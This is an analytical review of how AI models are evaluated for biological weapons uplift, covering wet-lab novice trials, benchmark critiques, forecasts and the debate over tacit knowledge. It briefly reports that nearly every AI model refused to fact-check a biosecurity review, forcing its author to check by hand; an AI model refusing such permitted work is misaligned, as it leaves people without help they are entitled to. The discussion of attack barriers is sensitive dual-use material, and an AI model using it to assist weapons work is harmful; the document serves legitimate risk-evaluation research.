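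Staff and money are harder to separate over a longer period, because a group with secure funding can train people and keep them between projects. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, its account of the trial, the nonprofit Active Site writes that repeating large experiments will take "sustained commitment and resources". Its support for this trial came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation.

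SecureBio's recent growth suggests that steady funding can expand a testing team fairly quickly. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio's AI team tripled in size in 2025. A multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving allowed it to plan further ahead and hire. It also had grants from the Frontier Model Forum, a contract with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a share in a contract from the EU's AI Office. However, most of the team's work is on benchmarks and automated tests, and it is less clear that a wet-lab team could grow as quickly.

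Whether too few people do this work depends on what counts as the work. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) names 20 organisations that carry out or fund research on AI and biosecurity, and adds all the frontier developers and "many, many others", so the field as a whole does not look neglected. But the list includes philanthropic funders, policy institutes and groups that work on screening DNA orders, and hardly any of the listed organisations have run a randomised laboratory trial.

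Before the 2025 trial, the published attempts were small or short. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports on a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never done wet-lab work. According to its abstract, such studies are difficult to execute well and can take months to plan and run.

Developers have organised large studies that did not need a laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a written-planning trial by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The organisers divided non-experts into three groups to measure separately how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one. A company that can run such a trial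 for four kinds of weapon has the money and administrative capacity for a large human study, so the shortage seems specific to laboratory trials.

Neither the leading developers nor governments appear to publish their total spending on biological testing, which makes it harder to judge whether testing is under-resourced. Mueller and Donoughe name their funders but don't give amounts. The case for a shortage therefore rests on how few trials there have been and on the accounts of people who run them. This is reasonable evidence that the field produces too few wet-lab trials, but it does not show how much another $10 million would help.

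### Trials that outlast the models

Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. SecureBio, for example, got access to GPT-6.2 on 26 October 2026, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later, 22 days after SecureBio first got access. Participants in the 2025 trial spent more than twice that long in the laboratory, and Hong and colleagues then needed almost six more months to publish.

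More money would shorten some of this. A permanent team could keep a laboratory ready, get ethics approval in advance, recruit participants before a model was finished and analyse the results faster. But it could do little to shorten the eight-week trial, because laboratory work involves waiting and the trial partly measures how much novices learn with practice. If the next trial gives people longer to finish, as Hong and colleagues suggest it might have to, the mismatch will get worse.

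By Righetti's count, four new frontier models came out during the trial. Hong and colleagues let participants use new models from the three companies whose products they had selected, but GPT-5 was available for only the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last five. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version for the whole study, so that the intervention stays the same.

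If the organisers use a fixed version, they get a clear result about a model that may be out of date when they publish. If they add new models, the result describes a mixture, and they learn very little about the newest one. Adding them has some merit in a study of misuse, since a real attacker would presumably switch to a better model as soon as one appeared. But Hong and colleagues could not then say how much uplift any single model had given.

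The trial's results may already be out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled poorly written questions much less well. They expect that a trial with newer models could find more uplift. A null result from August 2025 is therefore weak evidence that a model released in December 2026 would give novices no uplift.

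A slow trial is still useful. The 2025 trial produced the first good estimate of how novices perform without AI, which experts had disagreed about. That estimate will probably stay accurate for longer than the results for the AI group, and anyone interpreting a later trial can use it. Because the conversations were stored, Rodriguez and colleagues could also look for the models' mistakes more than a year later. Righetti had named such reading of hundreds of pages of transcripts as one of the new demands on trial staff.

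Righetti proposes regular trials alongside the faster tests, and does not expect a trial before every release. A result that arrives after release is still useful if the developer can strengthen its safeguards in response, as it can when the model runs on its own servers. He acknowledges in the METR post that this does not work if the developer cannot take back the release, or if the possible harm before the next trial is intolerably high. He also wants companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows that they need them, because the recent classifiers for chemical and biological risks probably took teams of engineers months to build.

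Faster AI development would weaken this compromise. MCNAIR warns that tests depending on lengthy expert judgement may become impractical or out of date as progress accelerates, and that the problem is worse for models a company uses internally. It suggests quickly building new automated tests aimed at the specific obstacles that prevent catastrophic harm. These would fit the release schedule, but someone would still have to run slower human trials to check that high scores reflected real help with laboratory work.

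### The missing trials of experienced people

The largest gap is in who has taken part. A literature survey from May 2026 covered 11 relevant uplift trials. Only two took place in a wet lab, the Los Alamos pilot and the 2025 trial, and both used novices, so the survey included no wet-lab trial of experts or even of people with some biology experience. The survey was not systematic, and developers may have done private work, but no wet-lab trial of more experienced people appears to have been published since.

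Later publications have mostly focused on novices again. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, relies on the 2025 novice trial for its evidence of uplift in laboratory tasks. Gupta and colleagues deliberately excluded people with medium or high skill from their planning trial. For the biological part, that ruled out anyone who had completed an undergraduate degree in biology.

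That limit excludes some of the people developers are most worried about, including biology graduates, who fall under CB-1, and the recent PhDs on a CB-2 team. Trained people already have laboratory skills, can ask a model better questions and are more likely to notice its mistakes. They also need less help to become capable of serious harm. They may therefore be the first people a model makes dangerous. If so, a trial limited to novices would detect the problem late.

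There is some controlled evidence about experts, but it comes from written work. Anthropic's defensive planning exercise for Mythos 5.1 had no control group, involved only five biologists and lasted 16 hours. Anthropic reports that seven of the nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model, but none of them had to try. MCNAIR thinks that the human tests behind the CB-2 decision may have involved fewer than ten experts, and wants Anthropic to recruit more. A bigger budget could probably fix at least this shortage within months.

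A wet-lab trial of trained individuals also looks feasible. Active Site says its method could extend to PhD students, and blinded scientists could still check the results against known right answers. The trial would cost more per person, since biologists' time is expensive and few could spare 39 half-days. The organisers would also need harder tasks.

Righetti thinks studies of expert teams working on something new are possible, but expects them to be substantially harder to design, staff and supervise than novice trials. Mueller and Donoughe describe uplift at the "super-expert" level as the most challenging problem on SecureBio's list. The success of the 2025 novice trial is weak evidence that anyone can solve it, because that trial used established procedures and participants who were fairly easy to recruit. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting designs for expert studies now. The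 novice trial took over a year, so even if an expert study went just as smoothly, a team starting in December 2026 would not have results until 2028.

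## The case that current tests mislead

More trials will help only if people draw the right conclusions from them, and some critics doubt that people are doing so with existing tests. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND, along with several scientists at SecureBio, think assessors are too reassured by what novices can't do in a laboratory. Others think high test scores have caused alarm about weapons that hardly anyone could make, with or without a model.

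### Too much comfort in missing skills

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute the common assumption that a would-be attacker needs tacit knowledge. They think this assumption creates a false sense of security. An assessor who accepts it can see a model outscore virologists and still conclude that the model poses little danger, because a chatbot can't pass on years of practice.

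One approach is to break tacit knowledge into smaller parts, such as obtaining materials and carrying out procedures, and ask whether someone could explain each part in words. If so, a language model might be able to explain it too. In *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), Turner treats this partly as a matter of definition, because knowledge is no longer tacit once somebody can express it in words.

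Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is a Norwegian extremist who had no scientific training but learned enough from the internet to make explosives. His notes show that he had to choose between methods and solve unexpected problems, which is much of what people mean by tacit knowledge. They consider his work more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. They also questioned three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and judged that the models gave accurate guidance on a demanding virology task.

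If Brent and McKelvey are right, the tests of the time missed a real danger. Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet under Level 2, so the precautions it took for Claude Opus 4 would have come too late. Meta had published the weights of Llama 3.1, so no later safeguard can cover every copy. In a preprint of their paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey feared that it might already be too late for better benchmarks to make much difference. In the final version, they still support better benchmarks, partly to guide work on making future models safer, but suspect that preventing a catastrophe may take broader measures.

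The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes learn difficult practical work alone, but one success doesn't show how many others failed. He also had no AI model, so if the internet was enough for him, the case casts doubt on the tacit knowledge barrier but does not show any uplift. The conversations with the models show what the models can explain, but not whether a novice could follow the explanation in a lab, or would have done worse with a search engine.

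Jia, Bostock, Mak and four SecureBio colleagues make a narrower argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026). They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but object to grouping it with basic bench skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, but needs weeks to months to learn to run a whole procedure reliably or recognise common failures. By their estimates, learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience.

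Their argument depends on the premise that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so an attacker without expert judgement could still be dangerous. As evidence that many people can acquire these skills, they cite the about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that US institutions awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students a year who enter iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems. They add that training material is easy to find and that many procedures tolerate some error.

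These numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work when they are taught. They are less informative about someone working alone, since most students have an equipped laboratory and an instructor to ask. Outsiders would also find it hard to check the premise about the simplest route, because publishing a full defence of it would be dangerous.

Both arguments imply that more people could already do harm than officials assume. But the easier it is to learn the skills without a model, the less a model can add. Jia and colleagues leave the effect of AI to a later article, so their argument mainly gives a reason not to dismiss a worrying test result just because the user has never worked in a laboratory.

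### Alarm without evidence of real danger

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) was an early and influential statement of the opposite criticism. The 13 researchers came from universities, research institutes and the AI developers Cohere and Mistral. They reviewed the published evidence and concluded that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack beyond what the internet already allowed.

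The paper listed four studies of language models. One found that students with no scientific training could get worrying help, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. The early RAND and OpenAI trials had a proper baseline and found no significant uplift. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3, but gave too little detail for readers to tell whether it was significant. These studies were thin support for any firm conclusion. It was safer to conclude that nobody had shown a danger than that there was no immediate danger.

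The review's criticism of what the studies measured holds up better than the rest of it. Getting information is an early step towards an attack. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and then has to produce and release something harmful. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that connected better access to information with success at any later step. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world had the necessary skills and access to materials. Jia and colleagues count more than four times as many biology degrees in one country in a single year. The two figures measure different things, and the critics disagree about which group more closely matches the potential attackers.

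Peppin and colleagues also called for more attention to AI tools built for biology, though they found these tools were still unreliable and needed expert users. They asked for analysis of the whole chain of steps, and for experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions.

The evidence has changed considerably since then. In the final version of the review, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) noted that OpenAI's deep research tool could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was starting to match people on several biology benchmarks. They still called the danger "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but warned that dismissing it would be irresponsible. By then, Anthropic had reported the large gains in its planning trial of Claude Opus 4, which did not fit a general finding of no uplift in planning.

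Some of their reasons for doubting that language models could affect later steps have also weakened. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI agents can now operate specialised biological tools and laboratory equipment for a user. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes one such system, AutoDNA, in which agents plan and run molecular biology experiments from ordinary requests. But people built and stocked that laboratory, fixed some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. Turner notes that the work does not show that novices can do anything dangerous with AutoDNA.

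There is also now some evidence from real use. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for risky biology research. These cases make it harder to treat misuse as purely hypothetical, but they do not measure uplift, because trained scientists might have managed without the model.

The 2024 conclusion about information and planning is therefore out of date, but the call for evidence about the whole chain is still valid. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, makes the same call in more detail in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She argues that since the 1980s analysts have predicted that each new technology would make biological weapons easy to produce, and have repeatedly mistaken access to instructions for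 the ability to use them.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best example is the Soviet anthrax programme. A production site in Kazakhstan received detailed protocols and samples from the institute that had designed the weapon. Its staff were professionals with state support, but they could not make the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the site then took three more years. She concludes that some knowledge belongs to teams and organisations, so no individual can write it all down.

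### What a score leaves out

Turner's 2026 review covers work on benchmarks, human trials, screening of DNA orders and developers' policies. Turner, who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, focuses on the gap between what evaluations measure and an estimate of real-world risk. The gap is large because a test score describes only the model, while a risk estimate also needs assumptions about who would use the model, what they could already do, what else would stop them and how much harm would follow.

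In *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), Turner concluded from two 2026 trials that the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology were falling faster than the physical ones. A benchmark of written questions could therefore track the fall in intellectual obstacles well and still be a poor guide to the physical ones.

Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, examined eight developers' own biological tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025). Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI found no published biological evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, so the public knew least about whether some widely used models were dangerous.

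Ho and Berg thought the Virology Capabilities Test was substantially more informative than the other common benchmarks. In one popular alternative, models look for errors that the designers inserted into public protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct version. Another consists mostly of textbook-style questions. Models had already reached the top scores on most of these benchmarks, and the remaining tests often came with too little detail to interpret.

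For its planning trial, for example, Anthropic set a threshold of five times the internet-only group's score. That group scored 25%, so the threshold was 125%. Ho and Berg could not tell whether a score above 100% was possible, because Anthropic had not published the scoring range. If it wasn't, no participant could have reached the threshold, however much the model helped. Withholding hazardous content is reasonable, but publishing the scoring range would pose little risk.

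They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that a model could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon. They still thought Anthropic's precautions were largely justified, because the results made the danger plausible and nobody could rule it out.

*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) estimated statistically how difficult each task is and how well it distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones. It found that many tasks no longer provide useful information, but a group of difficult ones still does. Models' recent gains have been concentrated in difficult tasks that are thought to matter for real risks. This makes the better benchmarks harder to dismiss as uninformative, though the link between those tasks and real attacks is still theoretical.

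### How much hands-on skill an attacker needs

The two sets of critics therefore agree that a benchmark score can't establish whether a model is dangerous. Brent and McKelvey want tests that follow a user through each important part of the work, while Peppin and colleagues want studies of the whole chain. Their proposals are similar, but they disagree about what to believe until someone carries them out.

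Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies to Brent and McKelvey that describing a skill doesn't transfer it. A model can explain what a step should look like, but the user may not notice that their own attempt looks different, and a beginner can't tell when the model's advice is wrong. Olvera similarly argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills through hands-on mentorship and can't acquire them by reading everything on the internet. On this view, breaking tacit knowledge into describable parts leaves out what can't be described.

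The strongest counterargument is that an attacker doesn't need all of this tacit knowledge. The Soviet programme was making a military weapon on an industrial scale, so its difficulties may be a poor guide to what a small group could do with a contagious agent. Jia and colleagues would also say that repeated practice is enough to learn many of the physical skills. Other knowledge may only have seemed tacit because it was scattered, as Jasper Götting, a SecureBio researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, suggested after a model beat most virologists on troubleshooting questions. People may need years of experience to connect facts that a model can draw on all at once.

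The sceptics can reply that a small group has fewer people to cover the necessary skills, and that secrecy makes it harder to learn from others. This seems right for complicated projects, and it is one reason evidence about individual laboratory tasks is not enough to show whether a group could build a weapon.

The sceptics' argument that models give bad advice is less secure than their argument that novices lack physical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that wrong answers from the models, and not only a lack of hands-on skill, may explain part of the low success in the 2025 novice trial. Better models can correct the wrong answers without improving novices' physical skill. Model improvements should therefore worry sceptics who rely mainly on the models' mistakes more than those who rely on physical skill.

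### The other obstacles

The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in biological and biomedical sciences, as Transformer points out, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told the outlet that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use them. If motive is the main constraint, a model that teaches laboratory work may do little to make attacks more likely.

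Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, draws a different conclusion from the rarity of biological attacks. He worries that many people want to cause mass harm but lack the ability, and that AI could give it to them. On this view, attacks have been rare because motive and skill seldom occur in the same person. Batalis counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, which makes it hard to tell whether lack of knowledge or something else was the obstacle.

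Infrastructure is harder for a chatbot to supply. Ho and Berg report that virologists consider the necessary laboratories expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed, but add that many people already have access to one. The need for a laboratory is therefore a serious obstacle for an isolated novice but a much smaller one for a disgruntled laboratory worker. Consistent with this, most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors than novices.

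Peppin and colleagues argue that these later obstacles could keep the chance of an attack low even if a model makes planning much easier. In an example with invented figures, the chance of success stays low but quadruples. Suppose 10% of the people who try can produce a sound plan, and 1% of those with a sound plan overcome everything else. One attempt in 1,000 then succeeds. If a model raises the first figure to 40% and changes nothing else, four attempts in 1,000 succeed.

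The chance has quadrupled, although it is still low, as the sceptics say. The increase would be smaller if people who needed the model's help with planning were also worse at the later steps, which seems likely. The later obstacles would therefore be reassuring mainly if they stopped nearly everyone the model had helped. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks they often would, because each stage needs different expertise and a failure at any stage can ruin the project. Brent and McKelvey think models can help with more of the stages than assessors assume. Tests that cover only planning or only laboratory work cannot settle this disagreement.

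### Who has to prove what

Peppin and colleagues quote Carl Sagan's line that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" in their conclusion, and put the burden of proof on those who say AI increases the danger. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also wants evidence before regulation, and proposes observing what scientists can and can't do with AI. She warns that policies based on worst-case scenarios can hold back useful research and waste money, as she thinks several biosecurity projects did after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

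Turner ran into a small example of this problem when he tried to use AI agents to check the facts in his review. Nearly every model refused because of the subject, and he eventually finished the checking by hand.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* contains the most direct reply to the demand for proof. It ranks evidence from least to most convincing: theoretical arguments, tests of models, laboratory trials with people, and actual attacks or near misses. Each level costs more than the one before, and the last comes too late to prevent harm. Even an attack might not settle the question, because investigators would have to show that the attacker could not have succeeded without AI. SecureBio therefore argues that people who reject tests of models altogether are asking for evidence that the field can't produce before each release. It adds that wrongly declaring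 a dangerous model safe is far worse than wrongly declaring a safe model dangerous.

Sceptics reasonably reply that if a low score means the testers didn't try hard enough, and a high score means danger, no result could ever reduce concern. SecureBio partly avoids this problem by accepting that a poor result is evidence against a risk if testers tried hard to draw out the model's abilities, but this matters less as models reach top scores. Anyone who wants to keep precautions should be able to say what evidence would justify relaxing them.

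Neither side's rule works well for every decision. A developer can reasonably turn on a filter without proof, but broader measures need a stronger case. According to Turner's account, Brent and McKelvey favour controls on who can use the most powerful models, which could shut out many legitimate researchers. Neither their conversations with three old models nor a high score on a virology quiz is enough on its own to justify such controls. By contrast, a developer that wants to publish a model's weights should have to show that the model is safe enough.

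Some measures would help whichever side of this argument is right. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Batalis agreed that filling basic gaps in biosecurity would help most. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would prioritise stronger export controls and inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, which would obstruct a weapons programme whether or not it used an AI model.

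## Do test scores predict laboratory success?

Models now do well on written biology tests, but it is much less clear whether using one would help a person do better in the laboratory. In a 2026 METR publication, Righetti frames the question as whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory tasks they couldn't otherwise do.

The best evidence comes from two studies published in February 2026. Both gave novices models from around mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Novices with models were more than three times as accurate as those without on written and computer-based problems in one study, but no more likely to complete the main tasks in the other, which involved physical laboratory work. Because the models were of the same generation, progress in AI doesn't explain the difference. It probably arose partly because much of the benefit didn't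 carry over to laboratory work, and partly because the laboratory trial was too small to detect a benefit.

### Written and computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them had mostly studied subjects such as English, film or psychology. Over two months they answered questions from six benchmarks, alternating between questions where they could use models and questions where they had only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of these did a single long computing task, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest task.

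Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they grow faster than the chance of success itself. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with models, so novices with models were right about 3.5 times as often. That is still a large gain, and 3.5 is the fairer number to compare with the laboratory trial's results, which are ratios of success rates.

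Novices with models did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test they scored 28%, against 5% for those without models, and on a similar test about human pathogens they scored 41% against 10%. The exception was a long virology design task, on which the group without models scored slightly higher (58% against 53%). Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave all participants the most relevant paper, so nobody had to search for it. If so, models usually help partly by finding the right source. People with models also corrected major errors more often, though the estimate of the difference is very imprecise.

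Novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, including the virology test (28% against 22%) and the pathogen test (41% against 31%). They lost on a test of molecular biology (25% against 33%). But the experts couldn't use models and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on these three tests. The result shows that a novice with a model and plenty of time can outscore a specialist working quickly from their own knowledge and the internet, but not that the novice is as capable as the specialist.

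Models working alone usually did better than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with models scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 61% and 42%. The novices therefore failed to use much of the models' ability even before any laboratory work, because they asked poor questions, chose badly between conflicting answers or overruled correct advice.

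On one benchmark, a broad exam of very difficult questions called Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models outscored the best model alone by 28% to 21%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add something on open-ended questions. I would be slower to accept it

, because a few participants found these questions posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that exam early.

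The novices were also overconfident. When those using models said they were completely sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without models. A confident mistake loses one mark on a written test, but someone who acts on it in a laboratory can lose several days' work before noticing.

Refusals probably did not hold the novices back much, since about nine in ten of those with models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. A more serious limitation is that only ten people answered the questions from the six written benchmarks, and they knew when they had a model. The difference in scores is too big for these problems to account for all of it, but the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues call it an urgent open question whether their results carry over to physical laboratories.

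### What happened in the laboratory

Active Site's trial, which ran for eight weeks from late June 2025, is the best available test of that question. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of the 153 novices to use models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques, but 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so as a group they were better prepared than most members of the public. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology answers, so those filters cannot explain the result.

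The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how. Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence, which stands in for the main laboratory steps in making a virus. The trial's main measure was how many people completed all three. Four people with models and five without did so.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up: handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
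| Core: cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Core: molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Core: producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Extension: measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any of them. Cell culture came closest to significance, with a p-value of 0.059, which means a gap at least this large in the models' favour would occur about 6% of the time if the models made no difference.

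Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap in cell culture success was wider, at 79.7% with models against 62.5% without (p = 0.025). There are three reasons to be cautious about this result. The p-values are one-sided, so they count only differences in the models' favour, and the more common two-sided test would roughly double them. Hong and colleagues also compared several tasks, which makes a low p-value more likely to arise by chance. And leaving out people who dropped out can upset the balance that random assignment created. However, the group with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Overall, there is reasonable evidence, but not proof, that the models helped with cell culture.

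Hong and colleagues also looked at how far people got in the tasks they didn't finish. They divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed each step except the last one in molecular cloning. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. The steps aren't independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones. But the pattern suggests that models helped novices get started and make progress, even if the novices rarely finished.

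### How much the null result rules out

The risk ratio for the core sequence, which is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, was 0.79. Taken alone, this would mean that models made people about a fifth less likely to succeed, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without models is 6.6%, the true rate with them could plausibly be between about 1.6% and 17%.

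The interval is this wide because only nine people completed the sequence. If two more people with models had completed it, the ratio would have been 1.18, and the trial would have appeared to show a small benefit.

Chance may have mattered even more than the number of successes suggests. Participants had to pass cell culture before they could attempt to produce the virus, so completing the core sequence meant succeeding at both virus production and cloning. If success at one were unrelated to success at the other, about two people in each group would have managed both, but four did in one group and five in the other. A few capable people therefore seem to have done well at everything, and the main result depended partly on which group they were assigned to. Random assignment is fair, but it can't guarantee an even split of so few people.

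Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated a separate effect for each task, but used results on each task to inform the estimates for the others, and it accounted for differences in skill between participants. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated risk ratio was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. The estimate for the core sequence was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

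The models probably helped. Hong and colleagues estimated the probability at about 86% for a typical task and 78% for the core sequence. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so its result is better treated as a best guess than as confirmation that the models helped.

Both intervals exclude very large average effects. If models had made novices five or ten times as likely to succeed, this result would have been very unlikely. But the data are consistent with either a doubling or no effect. The trial had only a 73% chance of detecting even a tripling of the odds of completing the core sequence. It therefore does not prove that mid-2025 models were useless to novices or that they produced a 40% improvement.

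The comparison with the written tasks is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues' novices were about 3.5 times as accurate with models, which is above the laboratory range's upper limit of 2.62. But their full interval, converted to the same scale, is roughly 2.4 to 5.3, which slightly overlaps the laboratory range. The people and tasks also differed. Models probably helped less in the laboratory than on the written tasks, but nobody can yet say with any precision how much less.

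These are also averages, which can hide a large benefit to a few people. Hong and colleagues checked whether the help participants got from models in cell culture varied with their reasoning ability, biology experience or previous use of AI, and found no significant differences. That is weak reassurance, because the trial was too small to measure the overall effect well, and comparing effects between subgroups takes a much larger trial.

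### What the forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe the answers from 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. These are the median forecasts for completing the core sequence:

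| Group | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists' predictions were furthest from the actual success rates and the superforecasters' were closest. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for trusting superforecasters over virologists in general.

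The forecasters' main mistake was about how hard the tasks were. With four successes among 77 people, the true success rate with models was very unlikely to be above about 13%, well below the median forecast of 27%. The trial is still consistent with the uplift implied by the forecasts, because the predicted rise from 12% to 27% is a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval. The virologists' predicted success rates were also far too high, but their medians imply a ratio of about 1.3, almost exactly the later pooled estimate for the core sequence. Dividing one median by another is only a rough guide to what people believed about uplift, but it suggests that forecasters mostly overestimated how well novices would do, rather than how much models would help them.

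Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. That result fits the view of Jia and colleagues that laboratory inexperience is weak protection, though the low completion rates for the other core tasks do not fit it.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage, counting accidents as well as attacks. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems right for a result with such wide intervals. The median would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found success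 rates of 25% with models and 5% without.

### The pilot at Los Alamos

Other researchers have run smaller hands-on studies. In one, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, researchers at Los Alamos had ten employees carry out a common three-day procedure with harmless materials. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

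On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had finished. A laboratory test then confirmed that three people with the model and two without it had made the intended product.

The first attempt shows an apparent threefold uplift, but if the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time. The later results are even harder to interpret, because experts gave brief guidance to people who got stuck. The researchers accept that the pilot was too small for statistical significance and say only that the results are consistent with uplift.

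The observations from these sessions are more useful than the success rates. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, and it confidently told them to press red buttons on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but volunteers then complained that its long answers slowed them down. A benchmark that scores only the final answer would not detect either problem, because a written answer can be correct in general but wrong about the particular machine being used, or correct but too long for a beginner to use.

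The researchers also recommend choosing tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete. With tasks that hard, a modest trial would clearly show a rise from 5% to 40% but could easily miss a moderate effect, as Active Site's experience shows. The pilot's other recommendation, to divide the work into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, would make moderate effects easier to detect. Hong and colleagues learned more from partial progress than from their main measure.

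### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The models scored well on tests but did not make novices more successful in the laboratory. The novices may have lacked the skill to carry out good advice, or the advice may have been poor.

Some of Hong and colleagues' observations suggest that written help has limits. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models came to see them as less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

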